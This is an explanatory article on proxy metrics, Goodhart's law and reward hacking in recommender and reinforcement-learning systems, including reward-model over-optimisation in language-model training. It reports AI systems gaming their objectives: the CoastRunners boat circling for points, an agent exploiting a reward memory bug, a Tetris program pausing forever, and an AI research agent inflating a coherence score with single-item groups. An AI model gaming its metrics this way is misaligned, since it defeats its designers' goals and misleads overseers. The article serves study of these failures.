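# Proxy metrics and optimising the wrong target in recommender and reinforcement-learning systems

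## What a proxy metric is, and how learning systems use one

A video service wants to satisfy its viewers. It cannot measure satisfaction directly, so it records how many minutes people watch and tunes its software to increase that number. The *intended goal* is what the designers, owners or users want, and it is usually hard to measure. Minutes watched is a *proxy metric*, or proxy, which is a measurable quantity that designers train or tune a system to increase in place of the intended goal. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard a system searches for high values of the proxy. It rises with the number of options the system can choose from, the amount of training, and the capability of the model.

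Until 2012, YouTube's search and suggestion features favoured videos that collected views, which rewarded videos that attracted clicks even if people then abandoned them. In September of that year, YouTube explained in a post to its video makers why it now favoured videos that lengthened the viewer's whole stay on the site, including time spent on the videos that followed. The company reasoned that more watching was a sign that viewers were happier with what they had found. The new design depended on that assumption, but the evidence in the post did not test it. YouTube reported that clicking had fallen and that watching, the new proxy, had risen. According to Fortune (2019), YouTube used such metrics as targets for both staff pay and its recommendation software, and by 2019 it was trying to define a replacement, "quality watch time".

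Watch time is one form of *engagement*, which means recorded user behaviour such as clicks, likes, shares and replies. Proxies are just as common outside computing. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth lists test scores for education, step counts for health, GDP for welfare and citation counts for good research. He also distinguishes several ways a proxy can fall short. It may cover only some of the things that matter, as a step count covers one part of health. It may cover all of them but weigh them crudely, because nobody knows the right weights. Or it may measure something that nobody values for its own sake but that tends to accompany the goal. Watch time is mostly of this last kind, since few people value minutes spent on a website for their own sake.

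### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning, a program (the *agent*) learns by trial and error from a numerical score (the *reward*). At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation (the *state*) and selects an *action*. It then receives a reward and a new state. The *reward function* is the rule that calculates the reward, and the *policy* is the rule, learned or written, that the agent uses to select an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy so that actions leading to high reward become more likely.

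The agent's target is normally the total reward over a run of steps, with later rewards counting for less. If γ is a *discount factor* between 0 and 1, the total is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. A γ near 0 makes the agent short-sighted, and a γ near 1 makes it weigh the distant future almost as heavily as the present.

*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) describes a music feed in these terms. The state is the listener's history so far, and the action is the next track. The reward is 0.1 times the fraction of the track played, plus 1 if the listener presses "like", so it ranges from 0 to 1.1. Tracks that listeners find for themselves enter the history but do not count as actions, because the system did not choose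 them. With γ set at 0.9, a like on the tenth track of a session counts about 39% as much as a like on the first.

That list does not include enjoyment. Likes and playing time serve as proxies for it, and the designers had to choose how to weight them. They made one like count as much as ten finished tracks.

### How a recommender chooses

The music feed is a *recommender*, a system that selects and orders items such as videos, posts or products for each user. Large recommenders work in stages. The first, candidate selection (or retrieval), narrows a catalogue of up to billions of items to a small set that might interest the user. A ranking model then scores and orders that set. *E2E-GRec* (2025) lists click-through rate (the share of people shown an item who click on it) and dwell time (how long they stay) as typical ranking targets. It also describes a third stage, in which the operator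 adjusts the list for business aims such as variety, fairness and income.

The main reason for the split is that a ranking model is too slow to run over the whole catalogue, so the first stage needs a faster method. One common method represents each user and each item as a list of numbers, computes the item lists in advance, and looks up the items whose numbers best match the user's. A second reason, according to Matveev and colleagues, is that ranking models learn from examples that were already relevant and so handle irrelevant ones badly. With two stages, a proxy can enter at more than one point. The ranking model can only order what the first stage passes on, and the two stages may have learned from different targets.

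Many recommenders are trained on logs of past behaviour to predict, from a user's history, which item that user will click or play next. They do not model what happens afterwards. A recommender trained on long-run reward does, so the two kinds of system can recommend different tracks to the same listener. Suppose that track A would earn a like and a full play, worth 1.1 on the scale above, after which the listener would close the app. Track B would earn a full play but no like, worth 0.1, and would lead to two more tracks worth 1.1 each. A system that considers only the next response picks A, but B has the higher discounted total, at 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × 1.1, or about 1.98.

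Training on long-run reward therefore corrects short-sightedness, but the system still pursues proxies. It seeks likes and playing time over a whole session instead of a single track. Even the gain in these proxies is hard to establish. Matveev and colleagues report a higher total session reward for their agent than for systems trained to predict the next item, but they estimated these figures from logged data and a model that simulates listeners' responses, without testing on live listeners. They also observe that some deployed recommenders described as reinforcement learning do not optimise long-term reward at all. Because those systems learn to agree with the existing ranking model, their target is a proxy for another proxy.

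### Where Goodhart's law comes from

Goodhart's Law, the usual name for the trouble with proxies, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation and began to target the money supply, which they hoped they could manage. Money can be counted in several ways, and each bank chose the measure that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. At a conference in Sydney that July, the British economist Charles Goodhart proposed as a law that a statistical pattern, however steady it has looked, will tend to break down once the authorities use it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers, identifies his contribution as the first reference to "Goodhart's Law".

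In his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls the remark a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He allows that the oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74 would have weakened the old relationships anyway, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

The American social scientist Donald Campbell had been making a similar point about public statistics, in versions dating back to 1969. He argued that the more officials rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. In Texarkana, contractors who would be paid for pupils' gains on a test taught them answers to questions on it. Some American police departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion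 of crimes solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more of the unsolved burglaries, possibly including some he had not committed. Campbell took this evidence seriously but described it as mostly anecdotal.

The wording that most people now quote came two decades later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper about the inspection of British universities, she drew on Keith Hoskin's work on the history of accountability and wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is much broader than Goodhart's remark, which concerned statistical relationships under government control. It is also more absolute, because Goodhart described only a tendency.

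Goodhart's law entered AI safety chiefly through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda that sets out five problems. One of them is *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward function. The agenda names Goodhart's law as one of several causes. In its example, an office-cleaning robot normally uses more bleach when it cleans more, so a designer might reward it for the amount of bleach it uses. The robot could then earn its reward by pouring bleach down the drain. Later work made the idea mathematical, beginning with *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which gave a formal definition of reward hacking.

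In the cases that Goodhart and Campbell had in mind, a measure fails because banks, police officers and teachers see what is being measured and change their behaviour. In the bleach example, the measure fails without anyone responding to it, because the learning system's search for a high score is enough to find the gap between using bleach and getting things clean.

### Four problems that look alike

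People say that a system "optimised the wrong thing" in at least four different situations, which call for different remedies.

In the simplest kind of failure, the proxy doesn't capture the designers' goal. The code runs as written and nobody cheats, but the designers themselves dislike the result. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might shut off its camera. To fix this, the designers have to change the target or optimise it less strongly.

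A software bug is a departure from what the programmers specified, such as a counter that records each view twice, and correcting the code ends the problem. In reinforcement learning, bugs are harder to separate from the effects of training, because an agent can come to depend on one. Amodei and colleagues imagine an agent that finds a memory error in the program computing its reward and uses it to obtain an enormous score. For the agent, they write, this is "simply how the environment works". The memory error is an ordinary bug, but the agent's systematic exploitation of it results from training.

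A system may also serve its owner's goal at other people's expense. In its 2012 post, YouTube mentioned both happier viewers and the extra revenue that more watching would bring its partners. If revenue is the intended goal and watch time produces it, the proxy has worked, even if viewers are worse off. The problem is then a conflict of interest between the owner and the viewers, and a more accurate proxy for revenue could make it worse. Amodei and colleagues define an accident by what the human designer had in mind, so their subject excludes harm that the owner accepts in pursuit of a goal.

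Finally, people may game the metric. Some video makers told YouTube that they were shortening their videos so that more viewers would reach the end, and others said they were lengthening theirs to collect more minutes watched. YouTube replied that neither tactic would reliably work. People can game a proxy only where it differs from the goal, so gaming often reveals a weak proxy. But the people changing their behaviour are outside the system, so part of the remedy is rules and enforcement.

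Game-playing agents give the clearest examples of a proxy that misses its goal, because there is no audience to exploit and no rival to cheat. One agent in a boat-racing game piled up points without finishing the race. A few agents also exploit bugs. Pricing algorithms more often raise the question of whose goal the system serves, since a program that keeps prices high may be doing what the seller wants. With video and feed recommenders, the proxy misses its goal, the system also serves the owner's commercial interest, and users manipulate the metric through what they post. Outsiders have trouble separating these effects because they would need to know what the company was trying to achieve.

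### Why designers use proxies anyway

Designers usually train a system on a proxy because they have no alternative. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot. Its designers would like to optimise how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. No one can supply that judgement for every training example, so designers use simpler measures, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. Similarly, a video service can log watch time for every viewer with no extra effort, but it could not interview each of them after each video. Some outcomes are known too late to use in training, and a few goals, such as a society's welfare, have no agreed measure.

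A proxy also tends to work well at first. Bleach use tracks cleaning when nobody rewards using bleach. Despite his pessimism, Campbell thought that achievement tests might well be valuable indicators under normal teaching aimed at general competence. Watch time had an advantage over clicks because it gave no credit for a video that people opened and left at once. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that in simple systems, engineers can often catch a bad target in testing or replace it once results disappoint, with some temporary loss of revenue. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses the term "benign Goodhart" for cases where certain mathematical conditions keep a proxy useful even under strong optimisation.

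Early success with a proxy metric gives little warning of later failure. Neth describes a university department that decides to maximise its number of publications. At first, its research improves as the count rises. But its members have limited time, and the count doesn't measure originality or significance, so they eventually submit variation after variation of the same paper. The number of publications keeps rising while the research gets worse.

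## Why stronger optimisation separates a proxy from its goal

In Neth's university department, the proxy failed because members had limited time. A proxy can also fail because its measurements are noisy or because people learn to manipulate it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sorted such failures into four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The distinctions matter because, under stronger optimisation, the goal sometimes keeps improving but lags further behind the proxy, and sometimes stalls or gets worse.

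### Four kinds of failure

*Regressional* failure comes from measurement noise. Suppose a video service features the film with the highest predicted rating. That film is probably good, but the system has also likely overestimated its rating. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable, since any inexact measure will diverge from the goal among the highest scores.

In *extremal* failure, optimising for very high scores leads to cases unlike those where designers first saw the proxy work. Among people who watch for between ten minutes and two hours an evening, longer viewing may well go with more enjoyment. Someone who logs nine hours may have fallen asleep while videos kept autoplaying. In that example, the relationship between viewing time and enjoyment changes at the extreme. The failure can also occur because designers fitted too simple a rule to ordinary cases, omitting a factor that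 was too small to notice there but becomes important at high scores.

*Causal* failure happens when the designers' intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. Suppose listeners who enjoy a song press "like" more often, and a music service responds by doubling the size of the button. Likes go up, but enjoyment doesn't change. This can happen without extreme scores, and even if the designers understood the original statistics perfectly. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who raises pupils' grades by altering them.

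*Adversarial* failure involves other people with goals of their own. If a music service pays uploaders for each play, some of them will write programs that play their songs all night. Manheim and Garrabrant call such failures "cobra effects", after a story about colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A promoter who knows that a chart counts plays has a reason to inflate them even if the service pays nothing. In either case, the outsiders cause the failure through one of the other three mechanisms. For example, the program that plays songs all night manipulates the metric just as the larger button does.

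### Picking the best of many noisy options

The regressional case can be worked out exactly in a simple model. Each option has a goal value U and a measurement error E, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The system can measure only the proxy P = U + E, and it picks the option with the highest P. Because U and E vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any given score, so an option with proxy score p has an expected goal value of p/2.

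With more options to choose from, the system applies more optimisation pressure. On average, the winning option looks like this:

| Number of options | Proxy score of the winner | Goal value of the winner | Goal value if the measure were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The goal rises with each row of the table, and so does the gap between the winner's score and its real value, which grows from 1.1 to 2.3. A designer who took the scores literally would overestimate the result by more with 1,000 options than with 10, but would still get a better result with 1,000.

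If the error varies more than the goal, it makes up a larger share of each score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that, for normal distributions, the goal's share is its variance divided by the sum of the two variances. If the error's standard deviation is twice the goal's, the goal's share is one fifth. That share never reaches zero, so this kind of error can waste effort but cannot make the goal fall as the proxy rises.

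*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional failure as seemingly the easiest kind to beat, because a designer can correct for it with Bayes' rule. Here, halving every score removes the disappointment but doesn't change which option wins, since every option is equally noisy. The correction can change the ranking when some scores are less reliable than others. For example, a video with five ratings should have its average pulled much further towards the typical rating than a video with 5,000.

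### When rare errors are enormous

The goal keeps rising in this example because very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when they are less rare, in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common way of training language models. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Its score is the proxy, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that score highly.

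Developers usually add a penalty for straying from the starting policy. They measure the distance by *KL divergence*, which for a new policy π and a starting policy π₀ is the sum, over all possible answers x, of

π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x)).

The KL divergence between the new policy and the original is zero when the two are identical, and it grows as the new policy favours answers that the original would rarely have given. Developers try to keep it small in the hope that the new policy will stay among answers that the reward model can judge accurately.

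An error distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Suppose the chance is 1/x³. A new policy could behave as before 99% of the time and give answers with an error above 1,000 the other 1%. This would raise the average proxy score by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15. If the policy instead gave answers with an error above 100,000 once in 10,000 times, the proxy gain would be at least as large, with a divergence of about 0.0024. Almost all the answers are the same as before, so performance on the goal hardly changes. If the errors were normally distributed, raising the average error by 10 standard deviations would require a divergence of at least 50.

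Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that with a heavy-tailed proxy, some policies reach arbitrarily high proxy scores with almost no divergence. If the goal has a light tail, it stays close to its starting level under these policies. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the outcome is no worse than not optimising. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They show that the tail of the error determines which form applies. In the results that *Take Goodhart Seriously* reviews, optimisation stays useful when the goal has the heavier tail, and becomes useless, then harmful, as the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's.

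The proof shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed penalty weight would more likely produce a different policy. They see more danger in capping the divergence, because the system can then raise its score only by making its rare errors larger or giving up quality elsewhere.

They also looked for heavy tails in two publicly available reward models. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous result on random text. They then used a search algorithm to look for text with extremely high scores. Mixing its best find into 1% of a model's answers would have produced a divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search found no sign of an exploit that would raise the reward a lot with little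 divergence, but it could cover only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it does not rule out heavy tails.

Light-tailed errors alone don't ensure that stronger optimisation keeps improving the goal. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty raises the goal indefinitely if the error is light-tailed and independent of the goal, and the goal has no upper limit. They doubt that real reward models satisfy the independence condition, and they show that some weaker conditions are not enough. In their counterexample, the goal is normally distributed, and the proxy measures it perfectly except when its value is between −1 and 1. In that range, the proxy adds normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. These errors are light-tailed, but very high scores come almost entirely from options in that range with large positive errors, so extreme selection never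 gets the goal above about 1.

### When the proxy leaves something out

A proxy can also fail without any noise if it leaves out part of the goal. For example, a system divides a budget of 10 between two things, a and b. The goal is √a + √b, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before, but the proxy counts only a. In a recommender, a might be minutes watched and b the variety of what people see.

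At the start, a = 2, b = 8 and the goal is 4.24. As the system shifts resources from b to a, the goal rises to 4.47 at the even split of 5 and 5. It then falls back to 4.24 at 8 and 2, and to 3.16 when a has all the resources. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 10. A designer who checked at the even split would have found both the proxy and the goal higher than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse the general case in which a person cares about several attributes of the world, the proxy includes only some of them, and the attributes compete for limited resources. If the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because any resources still supporting it could be used to increase the proxy.

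Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. It starts with a chronological or random feed, which has plenty of diversity and well-being. They ran the model with every possible pair of attributes as the proxy, and each time the total value eventually fell below its starting level. The numbers are invented, so the example shows how the mechanism works but does not estimate the size of the effect on any real platform.

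The paper's main theorem shows that the goal can fall even further, below any given level, if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must become impossible or undesirable, as is typical when returns diminish or costs rise. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the square-root example, the goal loses only a quarter of its starting value because b cannot go below zero. A high floor on an omitted attribute, perhaps set by a law or a fixed rule, also limits the damage.

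Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that optimising an incomplete proxy initially improves the goal if the proxy contains the attributes where extra resources currently add the most value and the system wastes nothing. At a = 2 and b = 8, moving a small amount of resources from b to a gains about twice as much value as it loses. At a = 5 and b = 5, the gain and loss are equal, and moving more resources to a beyond that point makes the goal worse off.

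Adding more measures doesn't always solve the problem. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent assigned to improve a system that sorts items into a hierarchy of groups. The agent raised its coherence score by making the groups so small that those at the deeper levels each held a single item. The developers limited the number of levels and added another measure, but in 15 runs the agent never met all three of their criteria for a usable hierarchy at once. This suggested that the criteria conflicted.

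### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy *unhackable* if it cannot be over-optimised, meaning that no change of policy can raise the expected proxy total while lowering the expected goal total. In symbols, if J₁ is a policy's expected total on the proxy and J₂ its expected total on the goal, no two policies π and π′ satisfy both J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

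They illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the robot gets a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and none for the kitchen. As long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable, since no plan beats another on the proxy while being worse for the owner. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one.

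The two-room reward is no longer a safe proxy if the robot can act at random. A plan that always cleans only the attic scores 1 and is worth 1 to the owner. A plan that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the bedroom nine times in ten, scores 0.9 but is worth 1.9. The proxy therefore ranks the worse plan higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general rule. When randomised policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the goal does, or if either the proxy or the goal gives every policy the same score. This is because expected total reward changes smoothly as a policy's probabilities shift. If two policies score equally on the proxy but not on the goal, a slight change to them can give the worse policy the higher proxy score. Restricting the choice to policies that score well on the proxy, or that are nearly deterministic, doesn't help.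 But if the system must choose from a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the goal.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. It counts every disagreement between the proxy and the goal, including those that training would never reach. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is technically hackable because it gives no credit for solving climate change, but no robot would learn to do that while training to wash plates. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily lead to hacking. Their results also cover only environments with finitely many states and actions.

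*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to practice. For a proxy that correlates with the goal under some *base policy*, such as typical human driving, it counts optimisation as reward hacking only if the result is worse for the goal than the base policy. Picking the best of 1,000 noisy options passes this test because the winner is much better than an average option, but it fails the stricter test because some options with higher scores are worth less than others with lower scores.

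### A geometric explanation and a rule for stopping

Skalse and colleagues show that a proxy and a goal can disagree, but they don't show when training will lead to that disagreement. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use geometry to study this question in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. For each policy, they count how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. These counts are the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces and sharp corners. A reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and a policy's total reward depends on how far its point lies in that direction.

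Training on the proxy moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the goal's, the goal improves at first. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid that blocks it, so it moves along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. That new direction may lead away from the goal. The policy turns again at each further face, and any of these turns can make the goal start to fall.

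Optimising a proxy can first raise the goal and then lower it, as an example with two quantities, x and y, shows. The proxy is x + y and the goal is 2y − x, where x cannot exceed 3 and y cannot exceed 1. From (0, 0), training raises both quantities equally until they reach (1, 1), where the proxy is 2 and the goal has risen from 0 to 1. Since y can go no higher, training then raises only x. At (3, 1), the proxy has doubled to 4 and the goal has fallen to −1.

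To see how common such falls are, Karwowski and colleagues generated small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random networks of states. In each, they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the goal and blended it with the other in varying proportions to make proxies. Performance on the goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 results. The drop was less severe for short-sighted agents. The pattern therefore occurs often even when nobody sets out to produce it, but the 19.3% is not an estimate for deployed systems, whose designers choose proxies deliberately rather than at random.

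The geometry also gives a rule for stopping training early, provided the designer has an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the goal. Training stops when the policy's gain in proxy reward per unit of distance drops below a threshold, sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction vector, because some goal within the permitted angle would then get worse. In the flat example, the angle is about 72 degrees and the threshold is about 1.34. The first stretch gains 1.41 per unit of distance and the second gains 1, so training stops at (1, 1), just before the goal begins to fall.

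Stopping early can also miss gains. Suppose the goal in the same example had been 2x − y, which lies at the same angle from the proxy. Continuing to (3, 1) would have raised its value from 1 to 5, but a designer who knows only the angle cannot tell the two goals apart and has to stop in both cases. In the experiments, early stopping prevented every drop but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the designer underestimates the angle, the guarantee no longer holds, and in the worst case the result is as bad as with no rule.

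### Measured curves for reward models

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI were among the first to measure over-optimisation in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on pairs of answers labelled by this "gold" model. They then optimised language models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

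They applied pressure in two ways: reinforcement learning, and *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted to each set-up. In both formulas the score rises, peaks and then falls. For best-of-n sampling the peak comes at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The researchers settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

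Larger reward models and more training data reduced the decline. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model did not over-optimise more, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. A KL divergence penalty worked like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute the loss in the α term to what Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional failure, and most of the β term to extremal failure. Noise alone could not have produced the fall. In extremal failure, a reward model might, for example, learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The experiment did not test adversarial failure, because the researchers considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. It also could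 not measure any gap between the gold model and what people want.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula for these curves also fits methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. These methods therefore have the same problem. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data support the hump shape more firmly than the exact equation.

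Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The smaller of K and log M sets the limit. With plenty of data, a larger K brings more gain. Once K passes log M, the comparisons hold no more information about which answers are better, and further optimisation brings no gain or does harm. Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

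Because of the logarithm, doubling the gain when data is the limit requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion. The theory behind the formula assumes that the true values of answers are independent and normally distributed. The formula also describes what a well-built proxy can achieve, so an actual reward model may do worse. The formula's curve levels off where Gao and colleagues saw a fall.

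Other recent findings suggest that a dramatic collapse is not the usual outcome. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model for legal reasoning, and the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise observes that large models rarely fail completely at a task, and that more often their answers come to look good in evaluation without meeting the real objective. These failures are harder to notice than a sudden drop in performance.

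### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Together, the theorems imply that if errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the goal, a system can still improve the goal however widely it searches. For recommenders, the second condition is the doubtful one. For example, clicks overstate the value of videos with misleading titles. These videos serve the goal badly, and a system that searches harder for clicks finds more of them.

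Capping the reward prevents a single response with an enormous error from dominating the average. In the music feed that Matveev and colleagues describe, the reward is at most 1.1 per track, so with their discount factor of 0.9 the total cannot exceed 11, however long the session. But a cap does not make the reward account for anything it leaves out, such as enjoyment or variety. It can also distort the target. Kwa and colleagues point out that capped rewards would give a trading program no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

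Choosing from a short list of options is safer than an open-ended search, mainly because people can check each option directly. A company choosing among five finished ranking models could ask users about all five instead of relying on the proxy. Skalse and colleagues similarly recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it.

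For anything larger, the designer needs information about the goal that the proxy cannot provide. The stopping rule requires a limit on the angle between the proxy and the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's local guarantee requires knowing which attributes currently matter most, which changes as the system acts. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from an expensive but trustworthy source, such as expert judgement. With such a source, a designer can optimise a flawed proxy for a while, but a rising proxy score alone does not show whether the goal is still improving.

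## Agents that score points without doing the task

People can watch a computer game and see whether a high score reflects the goal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for getting round the course.

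OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners would reflect how well a player raced, so they included it in an internal benchmark for racing games. The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after being hit. It steered in a large circle, timing its turns to knock over each target just as it came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its average score was 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than a boat could reach by completing the course normally.

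Nearly everyone who plays a racing game tries to finish, so among human players a high score probably reflected good racing. Training led the agent to play in a way that few people would try.

Clark and Amodei suggest three remedies. The agent could learn by imitating people, who would mostly try to finish the race. People could rate its attempts, and a very small number of ratings might have stopped the circling. Or a system could study many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward that favours finishing. They warn that many racing games only lightly penalise driving off the road, and a system that learned from them might assume the same where the stakes are much higher. They do not report testing any of the three remedies in the post.

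### Why a bonus for progress can backfire

An agent rewarded only at the finish may wander for a very long time before first reaching it, and until then it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called *reward shaping*. In *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind survey, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) treat the targets in CoastRunners as shaping that went wrong.

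Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, had found the same problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius near its starting point. It collected the reward whenever it rode towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

In a hypothetical boat race, a boat needs three moves to finish, first to a lagoon, then to a channel, and then to the finish line. Finishing earns 10 points and ends the race. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward on the third move counts for 81% of its value, so at the start, finishing is worth 8.1 points.

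To encourage the boat, the designer puts a target in the lagoon. The boat earns 4 points each time it arrives there, and the target reappears whenever the boat leaves. With the target in place, a boat that finishes gets 4 + 8.1 = 12.1 points. A boat that goes back and forth between the lagoon and the channel forever hits the target on every other move, starting with the first. Its total is 4 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …), or about 21.1, so the best policy is never to finish.

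Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of bonus that avoids this, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which can be a rough guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives a bonus of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If γ is 1, potential works like height on a hill. The agent gains points for climbing and loses the same number for coming down, so any walk that ends where it began earns nothing. If γ is less than 1, the bonuses cancel once they are discounted like other rewards. Over a run of steps they add up to

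[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens at every later step. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, provided the potential has an upper and a lower limit and is zero once the race is over. Since s₀ is the starting state, the bonus changes every policy's total by the same amount and cannot change which policy is best.

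Suppose the designer removes the target and sets the potential at 0 at the start, 4 in the lagoon, 8 in the channel and 0 after the finish. Moving from the start to the lagoon earns 3.6, and continuing to the channel earns 3.2. Turning back from the channel to the lagoon loses 4.4, so the agent gains nothing by circling.

| Policy | Reward for finishing only | With the target | With the potential-based bonus |
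|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the race | 8.1 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Circle forever | 0 | 21.1 | 0 |

The potential-based bonus leaves both totals unchanged, but the boat is now rewarded on its first move instead of its third. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of bonus changes the best policy in at least one environment. A designer who doesn't know the environment in detail therefore can't be sure that any other kind of bonus is safe.

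Under their theorem, a well-designed bonus preserves the original reward's goal, even if that reward is wrong. In CoastRunners, the points from the targets were the whole reward, so OpenAI would have had to add a reward for finishing before such a bonus could help. The theorem also concerns only the best policy, and an agent with limited training may settle on a worse one.

### Faulty rewards and faulty simulators

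By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 cases in which a system satisfied its objective as written without achieving what the designers wanted. One comes from a 2017 experiment with a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, because stacking the block raises that face. The arm instead flipped the red block over, which put its bottom face on top. To describe stacking properly, the reward also needed to require the red block to be the right way up and lined up with the blue one.

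In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy released a program that learned to play Nintendo games. When it was about to lose at Tetris, it paused the game and never resumed. Every other move led to a loss, while pausing preserved the position, and Murphy's objective did not penalise an endless pause.

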